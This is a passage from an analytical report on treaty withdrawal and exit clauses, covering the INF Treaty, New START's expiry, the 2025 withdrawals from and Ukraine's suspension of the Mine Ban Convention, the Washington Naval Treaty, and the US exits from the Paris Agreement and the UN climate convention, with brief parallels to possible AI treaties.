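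The 60 days ended on 2 February 2019. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) recounts that the United States then immediately suspended its obligations on the ground of material breach. The same day, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's extraordinary-events clause, citing Russia's continued violation.

If the United States had only given notice of withdrawal, it would have had to obey the treaty until August. If it had only suspended the treaty, its obligations would have returned as soon as Russia complied, and it would again have been barred from building the missiles it wanted to counter China's. Anderson, who foresaw two months earlier that it would do both, concluded that this would have nearly the same effect as an immediate withdrawal, which the treaty did not allow. He also thought that the administration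 was using Russia's violations to pursue wider aims as much as it was responding to them.

Xiouri (2020), in *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, explains that the treaty became multilateral when the Soviet Union broke up, since Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were parties as well as Russia. The United States could therefore suspend the treaty on its own in response to the breach, but could end it on that ground only if the other three agreed. Belarus, a close Russian ally, was very unlikely to agree.

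Xiouri also points out that the American position was confused. Suspending a treaty releases both sides from performing it towards each other, but the United States spoke of suspending only its own obligations while demanding that Russia comply and destroy its missiles. On 2 February, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty too, and the Russian parliament passed a law to that effect in June. During the six-month notice period, the treaty was legally in force, but neither main party was carrying it out.

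The United States gave 60 days' warning, less than the Vienna Convention's usual three months, but it has not ratified the Convention, and customary law sets no fixed period. The United States had repeated its accusation every year since 2014, so Russia could hardly have argued that Washington had tolerated the breach.

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019. Defence secretary Mark Esper blamed "Russia's sustained and repeated violations" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019). Russia's foreign ministry blamed an American propaganda campaign in a statement the Daily Pioneer published as *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States* (2019).

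The treaty allowed research on ground-launched missiles but not building or testing them. The Pentagon had begun such research in December 2017 and planned its first tests for the month the treaty ended. European governments had much less control over events. German Chancellor Angela Merkel said that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty essentially designed for Europe, and that Europeans were "left sitting there".

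### A promise with no notice period

After the American withdrawal, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin suggested that each side inspect the other's suspect sites. By January 2022 the United States was willing to discuss limits, but it broke off the wider talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

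*Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) describes how Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles ended. In 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a mobile launcher based on the Mk-41 and able to fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned that April that deploying American missiles in Europe or Asia would end the moratorium. In June 2025 he described it as "coming to its logical end", according to *Russia May End Moratorium on Intermediate-Range Missiles, Deputy FM Says* (The Moscow Times, 2025). On 4 August the foreign ministry declared that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia was no longer bound by it, TASS reported.

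By then Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and three days before the declaration Putin had announced that mass production had begun. The moratorium had probably restrained Russia little, since nobody could inspect its missiles and Russia alone decided whether the conditions still held. But the declaration removed one of the few remaining starting points for a new agreement.

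### New START after the inspectors left

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. Either could withdraw earlier on three months' notice under an extraordinary-events clause.

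Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The two governments also exchanged detailed data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. These measures mattered because analysts can count missile silos and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile.

New START nearly expired in 2021. The first Trump administration had tried to bring China into the talks but failed in 2020. Joe Biden became president sixteen days before the deadline and agreed with Russia to extend the treaty for the full five years. The Senate had approved the extension option with the original treaty, so Biden did not need another vote.

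Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. In August 2022 Russia refused to allow American inspections, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions stopped its own inspectors from working in the United States. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. The US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty.

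On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and he signed the suspension into law a week later. He blamed American support for Ukraine and argued that future talks would have to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, so Russia could lawfully suspend it only with American consent or on one of the general grounds in international law, such as a material breach by the United States. The American government called the suspension legally invalid.

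Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal. If Russia had withdrawn, New START would have ended after three months and the United States could have deployed more warheads. By suspending, Russia kept the inspectors out while the limits on American forces stayed in place. Russia promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and its foreign ministry later acknowledged that the United States had made a similar commitment, according to BusinessDay.

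The United States responded with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that international law allows a state to take to push another back into compliance. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Unlike suspension for breach, they do not require the original violation to be material. In March 2023 the United States stopped sending its twice-yearly data. In June it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of its weapons, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld flight data from its missile tests.

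The countermeasures left the treaty in force but did not bring Russia back into compliance. They also meant that neither government was now giving the other the data that the treaty required. By early 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, an assessment cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors would have had a much better chance of determining whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

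### The unanswered offer

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. His offer did not include inspections or any other verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied.

In New START's last days, the United States and Russia reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that a Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without any agreement. Six days later, Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

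American officials had reasons for letting the limits lapse. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START did not cover Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. RFE/RL quoted him telling a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". Accepting the offer would also have meant relying on Russian figures that the United States could no longer check.

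Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, made the opposite case to a Senate committee two days before the expiry. She warned that if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its forces, Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could. Accepting Putin's offer for a year would have done the United States little harm, and it could have prepared for a larger arsenal in the meantime. Neither the offer nor the treaty's expiry dealt with China.

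### What remained in late 2026

No negotiations on new limits had begun by December 2026. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained of the delay and predicted that any talks would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) found only quiet mid-level talks with China on nuclear testing and the size of its nuclear forces.

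On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and announced a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. That may be an opening, though one omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Daryl Kimball pointed out in the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, had been holding a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

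New START's expiry ended the sharing of information and the treaty's consultative commission as well as the numerical limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which warns that each side may now plan for the worst. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) describes how governments are also losing the trained staff, working routines and professional relationships they need before they can negotiate. Rebuilding these would take longer than writing down a set of limits.

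Both countries can still watch each other's bases by satellite, and a separate 1988 agreement on giving notice of ballistic missile launches did not expire with New START. Russia's promise to respect New START's limits depends on American restraint and is not backed by inspections, much like its earlier moratorium on shorter-range missiles.

### How much warning did each side get?

The formal notice period was a poor guide to how long a partner had to prepare. The table gives the time from the first clear public sign that a commitment was in danger, followed by the formal notice the other side received.

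| Event | Public warning | Formal notice |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's alleged violation of the INF Treaty | None | None |
| US suspension of the INF Treaty, February 2019 | 15 weeks, from Trump's announcement | 60 days, from Pompeo's ultimatum |
| End of the INF Treaty, August 2019 | 9 months, from Trump's announcement | 6 months |
| Russia's suspension of New START, February 2023 | 6 months, from its refusal of inspections | None |
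| End of Russia's missile moratorium, August 2025 | 16 months, from Ryabkov's first warning | None |
| Expiry of New START, February 2026 | 5 years, from the extension | None needed |

A state that violates a treaty gives the other parties the least warning. If the American account is correct, Russia had been developing the 9M729 missile for several years before American officials noticed, and for about a decade before deploying it. The notice period in an exit clause offers no protection against a state prepared to cheat, so the other parties have to depend on their own intelligence and on inspections.

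The INF case also shows how a state can use a claim of breach to bypass a notice period. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, but the United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice. Russia denied the breach, and no court or commission could rule on the dispute before the suspension took effect. A government that wanted to leave a treaty quickly could make the same claim on weaker evidence.

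Both governments knew five years ahead when New START would expire, but they failed to prepare a replacement. They barely talked for most of that time. The United States broke off its regular talks with Russia on nuclear stability after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia suspended the treaty a year later.

### Does a fixed term protect a treaty?

A fixed term might discourage withdrawal, because a dissatisfied government can wait for the treaty to end. Neither party used New START's withdrawal clause in its fifteen years. The second Trump administration could have given notice at any time from January 2025, but it would have had to cite extraordinary events and take responsibility for the decision. Waiting a year for the treaty to expire had the same result and required neither. The fixed term may also have made it easier for Russia to promise in 2023 to keep to the limits,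 since the promise would last only three more years.

However, a treaty with a fixed term ends if the parties do nothing. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, so they continued until a president decided to leave, and each lasted about thirty years. New START lasted half as long and expired without either government withdrawing. Three treaties are too few to show that the fixed term made the difference, especially since relations between the United States and Russia were far worse in 2026 than in 2001.

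Negotiators also cannot know what the circumstances will be when a treaty's term ends. New START was first due to expire just after a change of US president, which saved the treaty, but its second end date fell during the war in Ukraine. Some proposed AI treaties also rely on fixed terms, and negotiators would be choosing an end date without knowing who will be in power or how capable AI systems will be by then.

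How long a fixed-term treaty lasts depends heavily on its rules for extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term, but its text required a conference to decide on its extension, and a majority of members could decide for all. New START could be extended only once, and only if both parties agreed. Once they had used that extension in 2021, they would have needed a new agreement to keep its limits binding, probably with the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. An informal pledge was the only quick way left to keep the limits.

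A treaty could instead renew itself every few years unless a party objected by a set date. Under such a rule, the limits would have stayed in force when Trump did not answer Putin. His administration might still have objected, since it considered a treaty without China out of date. Automatic renewal also would not have brought back the inspectors.

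## The Mine Ban Convention and withdrawal under threat of war

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, is meant to bind states even when they are at war, so its exit clause prevents a state at war from withdrawing until the fighting ends. In 2025 five states that feared a Russian attack gave notice of withdrawal while they were still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so it announced that it was suspending the convention.

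Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Parties to the convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Canada and its partners negotiated the convention outside the UN's disarmament talks, where any government could block agreement. This let them write a complete ban, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total.

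### How the wartime lock works

Article 20 lets any party withdraw without particular grounds, but the party's notice must include a "full explanation" of its reasons. Duncan Hollis, an American law professor, calls this "not a high bar" in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025).

Withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. But if the state is engaged in an armed conflict on the day the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Estonia, for example, gave notice on 27 June 2025, so its withdrawal took effect on 27 December. If Russia had attacked before then and the war had continued past that date, Estonia would have been barred from using anti-personnel mines until the war ended.

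Article 20 applies equally to an aggressor and its victim, even if the enemy never joined the convention. A government that fears invasion therefore has to decide to withdraw at least six months before the war starts, which may be before the danger is obvious.

### Five withdrawals in eight weeks

Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter bomblets over a wide area. That withdrawal took effect in March 2025, and an analysis on ReliefWeb called it unprecedented. The same month, the Baltic states and Poland announced plans to leave the mine ban, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. Finland soon made the same decision.

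The governments argued that mines would help them deter or slow a Russian invasion. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, cited the need to strengthen deterrence and defence (Xinhua, *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty*, 2025). Lithuania had announced in May that it would lay anti-tank mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus (Gosselin-Malo, *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*, 2025). The convention allows anti-tank mines, but soldiers on foot can clear them. Laying anti-personnel mines among them makes clearing them more dangerous.

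Critics doubt that the military benefit is large. The analysis on ReliefWeb argued that the withdrawals were mainly a way for governments to show that they would use every means of defence, and that the mines might hurt their own citizens more than an enemy. Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, disagree in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They write that Ukrainians do not believe mines are ineffective, because Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. This is good evidence that minefields slow an army, but weaker evidence for anti-personnel mines in particular, because anti-tank mines also played a part.

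All five parliaments approved withdrawal before their governments gave notice. Brussels Signal (2025) dates the Lithuanian vote to May, and Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) dates the Finnish and Polish votes to June. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the parties' December meeting, lists the dates on which the five states notified the depositary.

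| State | Parliament approved | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | By June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | By June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania waited until it had left the convention to open official talks on buying or making mines, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). It planned to start production in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. By October 2026, Finland had a plan to acquire a million mines. Overton's *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) criticized the plan as a danger to civilians. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported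 that Finland and Poland planned to manufacture millions of mines. Latvia and Estonia have been free to acquire, produce and use mines since 27 December 2025.

The five states told the other parties that they would still follow international humanitarian law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. Hollis doubts that customary law also bans mines, because so many military powers have stayed outside the convention.

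Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The five withdrawals cannot explain that figure, since the first took effect four days before the year ended.

### Ukraine announces a suspension

Ukraine became a party in 2006 with a stockpile of 6.4 million anti-personnel mines, and it has never finished destroying them. Zavorotko and Plotnikov point out that it kept reducing the stock even after Russia first attacked in 2014, from about 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. In 2016 and 2018 Ukraine urged the other parties to address attacks on members by states outside the convention, but according to the two lawyers, nobody responded.

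On 29 June 2025, two days after the Baltic states gave notice, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the convention. He argued that Ukraine needed "at least parity" with Russia, which used anti-personnel mines freely. But under the convention's wartime lock, a notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. Parliament therefore passed a law on 15 July, by 299 votes to none, to suspend Ukraine's participation instead. The suspension was to last until Russia's armed aggression had completely stopped, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention*.

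Ukraine notified the UN of the suspension on 18 July. The single-sentence notice, which the depositary circulated as the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5* (2025), invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article and dates the suspension from the previous day, 17 July. A note attached to the Ukrainian bill describes suspension as better than withdrawal because Ukraine shares the Mine Ban Convention's aims and intends to comply again once the threat has passed.

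### Can a state suspend a treaty that it may not leave?

The convention has no article on suspension. Ukraine concluded that the general rules of the Vienna Convention applied instead, and it invoked a fundamental change of circumstances. When it joined the mine ban, it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised not to use force against it. Ukraine argues that it could not have foreseen a Russian invasion, and that Russia then gained an unequal advantage by using mines on a mass scale. The note to the bill also alleges that Russian leaders intend to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

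Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) rejects this reasoning. Ukraine may not have expected this war, but it knew it might someday fight one and accepted a ban that applies "under any circumstances". The convention also forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty when it joins. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) argued that suspending the ban in wartime could amount to such an exemption.

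Human Rights Watch adds that Ukraine cannot use the rule on changed circumstances at all, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves the effects of an outbreak of war outside the Convention's rules. This argument is not conclusive, because a state could still look to customary law for an answer if the Convention does not settle the question.

In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, is more sympathetic to Ukraine's argument. He points out that the legal test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, which is harder to prove than that they could have. Ukraine may have joined on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight an enemy free to use mines. Kolb still considers the argument very uncertain, noting that no international tribunal has accepted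 a plea of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force.

The other general grounds are weaker. Russia never joined the mine ban, so it cannot have breached it. Even if Russia had joined and breached it, the Vienna Convention would not have let other states respond by suspending rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Hollis also rejects the self-defence argument, because a state's right to defend itself does not change the rules on which weapons it may use.

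Kolb also considers an argument for suspension based on the principle that a state allowed to do more may also do less. If Ukraine may withdraw from the convention, it should be able to take the milder step of suspending it. But the conditions for withdrawal would then apply to suspension too, so suspension would take effect only after the war.

The strongest argument against Ukraine's suspension is the convention's rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. The negotiators foresaw that a state at war would want to be released, and they wrote the rule to prevent it. Hollis makes this point against the plea of changed circumstances. The rule would have almost no effect if a state could get the same release immediately by calling its step a suspension.

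Ukraine also did not give the three months' notice that the Vienna Convention normally requires. Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October, a day before the three months ended. Norway objected on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. Australia, Britain, France and New Zealand issued other communications or statements. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines, but held that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect.

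At their meeting in Geneva that December, the parties affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The decision followed difficult negotiations, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The parties called on Ukraine, as a member, to engage with them and invited it to a continuing dialogue, but imposed no penalty. The final report does not list Ukraine among the participants, although it welcomes an updated Ukrainian plan for clearing mines.

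The meeting had no power to try Ukraine for a violation and could only state the parties' view. Hollis had predicted in July that governments would be reluctant to go beyond condemnation because Ukraine's position was so desperate. Some of them also had reason to object to the precedent. An article in Responsible Statecraft warned that governments could use the same reasoning to set aside the Geneva Conventions or the bans on chemical and biological weapons whenever a war went badly.

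### Did the withdrawals spread?

The timing suggests that the governments influenced one another. No party gave notice of withdrawal for more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Then five did so in eight weeks, and the Baltic states delivered their notices on the same day. If each government had been reacting only to the Russian threat, the notices would probably have been further apart.

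The five withdrawals look more like a joint decision than a chain reaction. The Baltic states and Poland announced their intentions together, and each government could expect less criticism than if it had left alone. All five states were allies or close partners of one another, so none left because it feared a neighbour that had left first.

Ukraine's decision is better evidence that withdrawals spread. In a statement quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), its foreign ministry cited the five withdrawals when announcing its plan to withdraw. Zavorotko and Plotnikov call them "arguably the last straw". But Ukraine had much stronger reasons of its own and might have acted anyway.

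The withdrawals have not spread beyond the region. Norway, the only other NATO member with a land border with Russia, stayed in the convention and objected to Ukraine's suspension. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new parties since 2017, and the convention still had 162 members in December 2026. Hollis contrasts the mine-ban withdrawals with those from a 1935 convention that barred women from underground mining. Thirty of that convention's 98 parties left as ideas about equality changed, and the International Labour Organization eventually abolished it. The mine-ban withdrawals all stem from one war, so they are weaker evidence that states are abandoning the norm.

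Withdrawals might spread faster among parties to a treaty between rivals. Latvia was in no more danger after Estonia regained the right to lay mines, but a state that limited its AI development would have good reason to fear a rival that stopped limiting its own.

### Did the wartime lock hold?

The rule that withdrawal cannot take effect during an armed conflict kept Ukraine legally bound by the convention. Without it, Ukraine could have given notice in July 2025 and left lawfully the following January. Instead, Ukraine has promised to comply again after the war, and other governments are pressing it to do so.

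The withdrawal clause did much less to restrain Ukraine's forces. Human Rights Watch had documented reports that they fired anti-personnel mines in and around Izium in 2022, and Ukraine was investigating those reports. A United Nations news report on the 2025 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, the campaigners' annual survey, describes signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls Ukraine's use a grave breach. Some of this use apparently came before the suspension, so the search for a legal way out does not explain all of it.

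Under the convention, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing country is at war, so Ukraine claimed to suspend the treaty instead. This has one advantage for the other parties, since a government that claims only to have suspended a treaty has less to undo when it returns. But a notice of withdrawal would have left the convention's rules intact, while Ukraine's claim, if other governments came to accept it, would weaken the ban for every party that later went to war.

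The lock may also encourage states to leave early. The five that withdrew in 2025 could not safely wait to see whether Russia would attack, because an attack might have kept them bound by the convention. The six-month notice period would have been a reason to hurry even without the lock, and none of the five is known to have left because of the lock alone. But a government able to suspend the ban on the day of an invasion would have had less need to withdraw in peacetime.

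Kolb raises the possibility that states will avoid joining humanitarian treaties if they fear being bound by them while fighting an enemy that is not bound. Tonga and the Marshall Islands, which joined the convention in 2025, are a poor test of this because neither is likely to be invaded. A better test would be whether Finland or Poland rejoined after the Russian threat eased, knowing that it could not leave again during a war.

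## Clauses that delay exit or keep duties alive after it

If a state is at war, the Mine Ban Convention delays its exit until the war ends. Some other treaties bar exit for a number of years, require long notice, or keep certain duties binding on a state after it leaves. The four treaties below have all lost members, or ended, under such clauses.

| Treaty | Lock-in period | Notice period | What continues after exit | Who can enforce it |
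|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No termination before the end of 1936 | 2 years | Nothing, because the treaty ends for everyone | The other naval powers |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 3 years from entry into force for the party | 1 year | No specific duties | Nobody |
| Energy Charter Treaty, 1994 | 5 years from entry into force for the party | 1 year | Protection of existing investments for 20 years | Arbitrators and national courts |
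| Rome Statute, 1998 | None | 1 year | Duties from the time of membership, and matters already before the court | The International Criminal Court |

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. Its text, published as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in accepting a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs.

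The treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if a party gave notice by the end of 1934. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. In either case, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five. Its approach to war was the opposite of the Mine Ban Convention's, because a party fighting a war that it thought affected its naval defence could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting stopped.

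By 1934 officers who resented the lower limit dominated the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline. Time reported that the whole world had expected the notice, and that the London Naval Treaty of 1930 would expire on the same day as the Washington treaty. The American government pointed out that the limits still applied and that governments had two years to consider what would follow. The governments met in London in December 1935. Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, and walked out the next month when those two countries refused.

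Japan started no battleships during the notice period. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* barred the parties from laying down replacement battleships until the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. But Japan could still prepare. Its designers worked on a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Its shipyards built submarine tenders that they could later convert into aircraft carriers. They also built cruisers with six-inch guns, which the navy replaced with eight-inch guns after the treaties had ended.

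Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day without treaty limits. The United States began one in October, and Japan began the *Yamato* behind screens in November. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, almost seven years after Japan gave notice.

The lock-in held the three largest navies to their battleship limits for more than thirteen years after the treaty entered into force in August 1923, without a court to enforce it. Each government knew that the others could respond to a violation by building more ships. Battleships were also hard to hide completely and took about four years to build, so two years' notice gave the other governments useful warning. It would have been much less useful if the Japanese navy had wanted something it could build in six months.

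Because one party's withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone, no party remained bound after its rival was free, as can happen under most multilateral treaties. But one dissatisfied member could also end an agreement that others wanted to keep. Britain, France and the United States had to negotiate a replacement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which they signed in March 1936. It dropped the limits on the total size of each fleet but kept limits on individual ships, and it required the parties to tell one another about a new warship before laying its keel. In 1938, when Japan would not deny reports that it was building larger battleships, the three governments raised their own battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

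### The Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Article 28, which the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) quotes, lets a party give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has bound it for three years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He could not give notice until 4 November 2019, three years after the agreement entered into force, and the exit took effect a year later, on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden, who won that election, applied to rejoin on his first day in office. The United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle, after an absence of 107 days. If Trump had needed to give only a year's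 notice, the country could have been outside the agreement for about two years and eight months.

The delay kept the United States in the Paris Agreement but did not make the country cut emissions. Trump said in 2017 that his government would stop carrying out its target, three years before it could lawfully leave. The agreement requires parties to have a target and report on their progress, but not to reach the target, so a court would have had little to enforce. The agreement's compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

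The three-year lock-in made no difference the second time. It had restarted when Biden rejoined, but it ran out in February 2024, while he was still president. Trump gave notice on 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, and the United States left exactly a year later. Any future return is likely to go the same way, because a three-year lock-in that starts when a president joins will mostly bind that same president. If a president rejoined in the spring of 2029, the lock-in would end in the spring of 2032, months before a successor could take office.

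During the Paris negotiations, a group of Latin American governments called AILAC proposed a much stricter clause. The draft already had the three-year lock-in and the one-year notice period. AILAC wanted to replace the notice period with a rule that a withdrawal would take effect only when the party's current commitment to reduce emissions had expired and the party had fulfilled all the duties connected with it. The other parties did not accept this.

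The American target in 2019 was to cut emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Under AILAC's wording, the notice Trump gave in November 2019 could not have taken effect for about five more years at the earliest. The clause would have stopped a government from leaving before its promise fell due.

It would also have created new problems. Read literally, the proposal might never have let a country leave if it had missed its target, and it named no one to decide whether a country had done enough. Governments might have protected themselves by choosing easy targets with early end dates. An outgoing government could also have bound its successor. Biden's administration submitted a target for 2035 in December 2024, a month before Trump took office, and lawyers would have had to argue over whether that was the country's "current" commitment.

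Drafters still copy the clause that the parties adopted. UNEP's *Output text of the Legal Drafting Group for consideration by the Committee* (2025), from the plastics treaty talks, has the same three-year lock-in and one-year notice period, and the lawyers who reviewed it recommended no changes.

### Leaving the climate convention

Only parties to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change can belong to the Paris Agreement. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave the convention, in a memorandum reprinted in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The United States gave notice on 27 February. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has left the convention.

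The notice period has again kept a country in a treaty without making it take part. The United States was still a party in November 2026, when the convention's members met in Turkey, but it sent no official delegation. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes American governors and members of Congress at the conference promising that their country would come back.

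Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and Joe Biden rejoined it the same way. The Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could use that approval to rejoin the convention after a withdrawal or would need a new vote.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that opposes most climate regulation, argues in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* that leaving the convention makes the Paris withdrawal much harder to reverse. CEI concludes that a future president would first have to persuade two-thirds of the Senate to approve the convention again, which would be hard.

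Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues instead that the Senate's approval of a treaty survives withdrawal. Senate resolutions approving treaties do not usually limit the approval to a single period of membership. Presidents often ratify a treaty years after the Senate has voted, so an approval does not lapse with time. George W. Bush took the United States back into UNESCO in 2003, apparently relying on the law that had authorized the original membership. Galbraith also argues that if withdrawal cancelled the Senate's approval, a president acting alone could erase a decision that belonged to the Senate. The argument would not apply if the Senate had written a restriction into its resolution, or if Congress passed a law cancelling the approval.

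In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) agree with Galbraith and find no such restriction in the 1992 resolution. A country becomes a party to the convention 90 days after depositing its papers, and to the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 could therefore restore both memberships by 20 May.

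Galbraith's case is stronger. Presidents already leave treaties without the Senate's approval, and it would be odd if the Senate's original vote couldn't stop a president from leaving but had to be repeated before the country could rejoin. If Galbraith is right, Biden might not have needed a new vote to rejoin the Treaty on Open Skies. But no court has decided the point. In *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, says judges might call it a political question or find that nobody had standing to sue. In that case the president's reading would prevail.

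In January 2026, Republican senator John Barrasso and 23 colleagues introduced a bill to stop a president from rejoining the Paris Agreement without the Senate's approval (DiGiacomo-Rapp 2026, *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals*). The Democrats' victories in the November 2026 congressional elections make the bill unlikely to pass soon.

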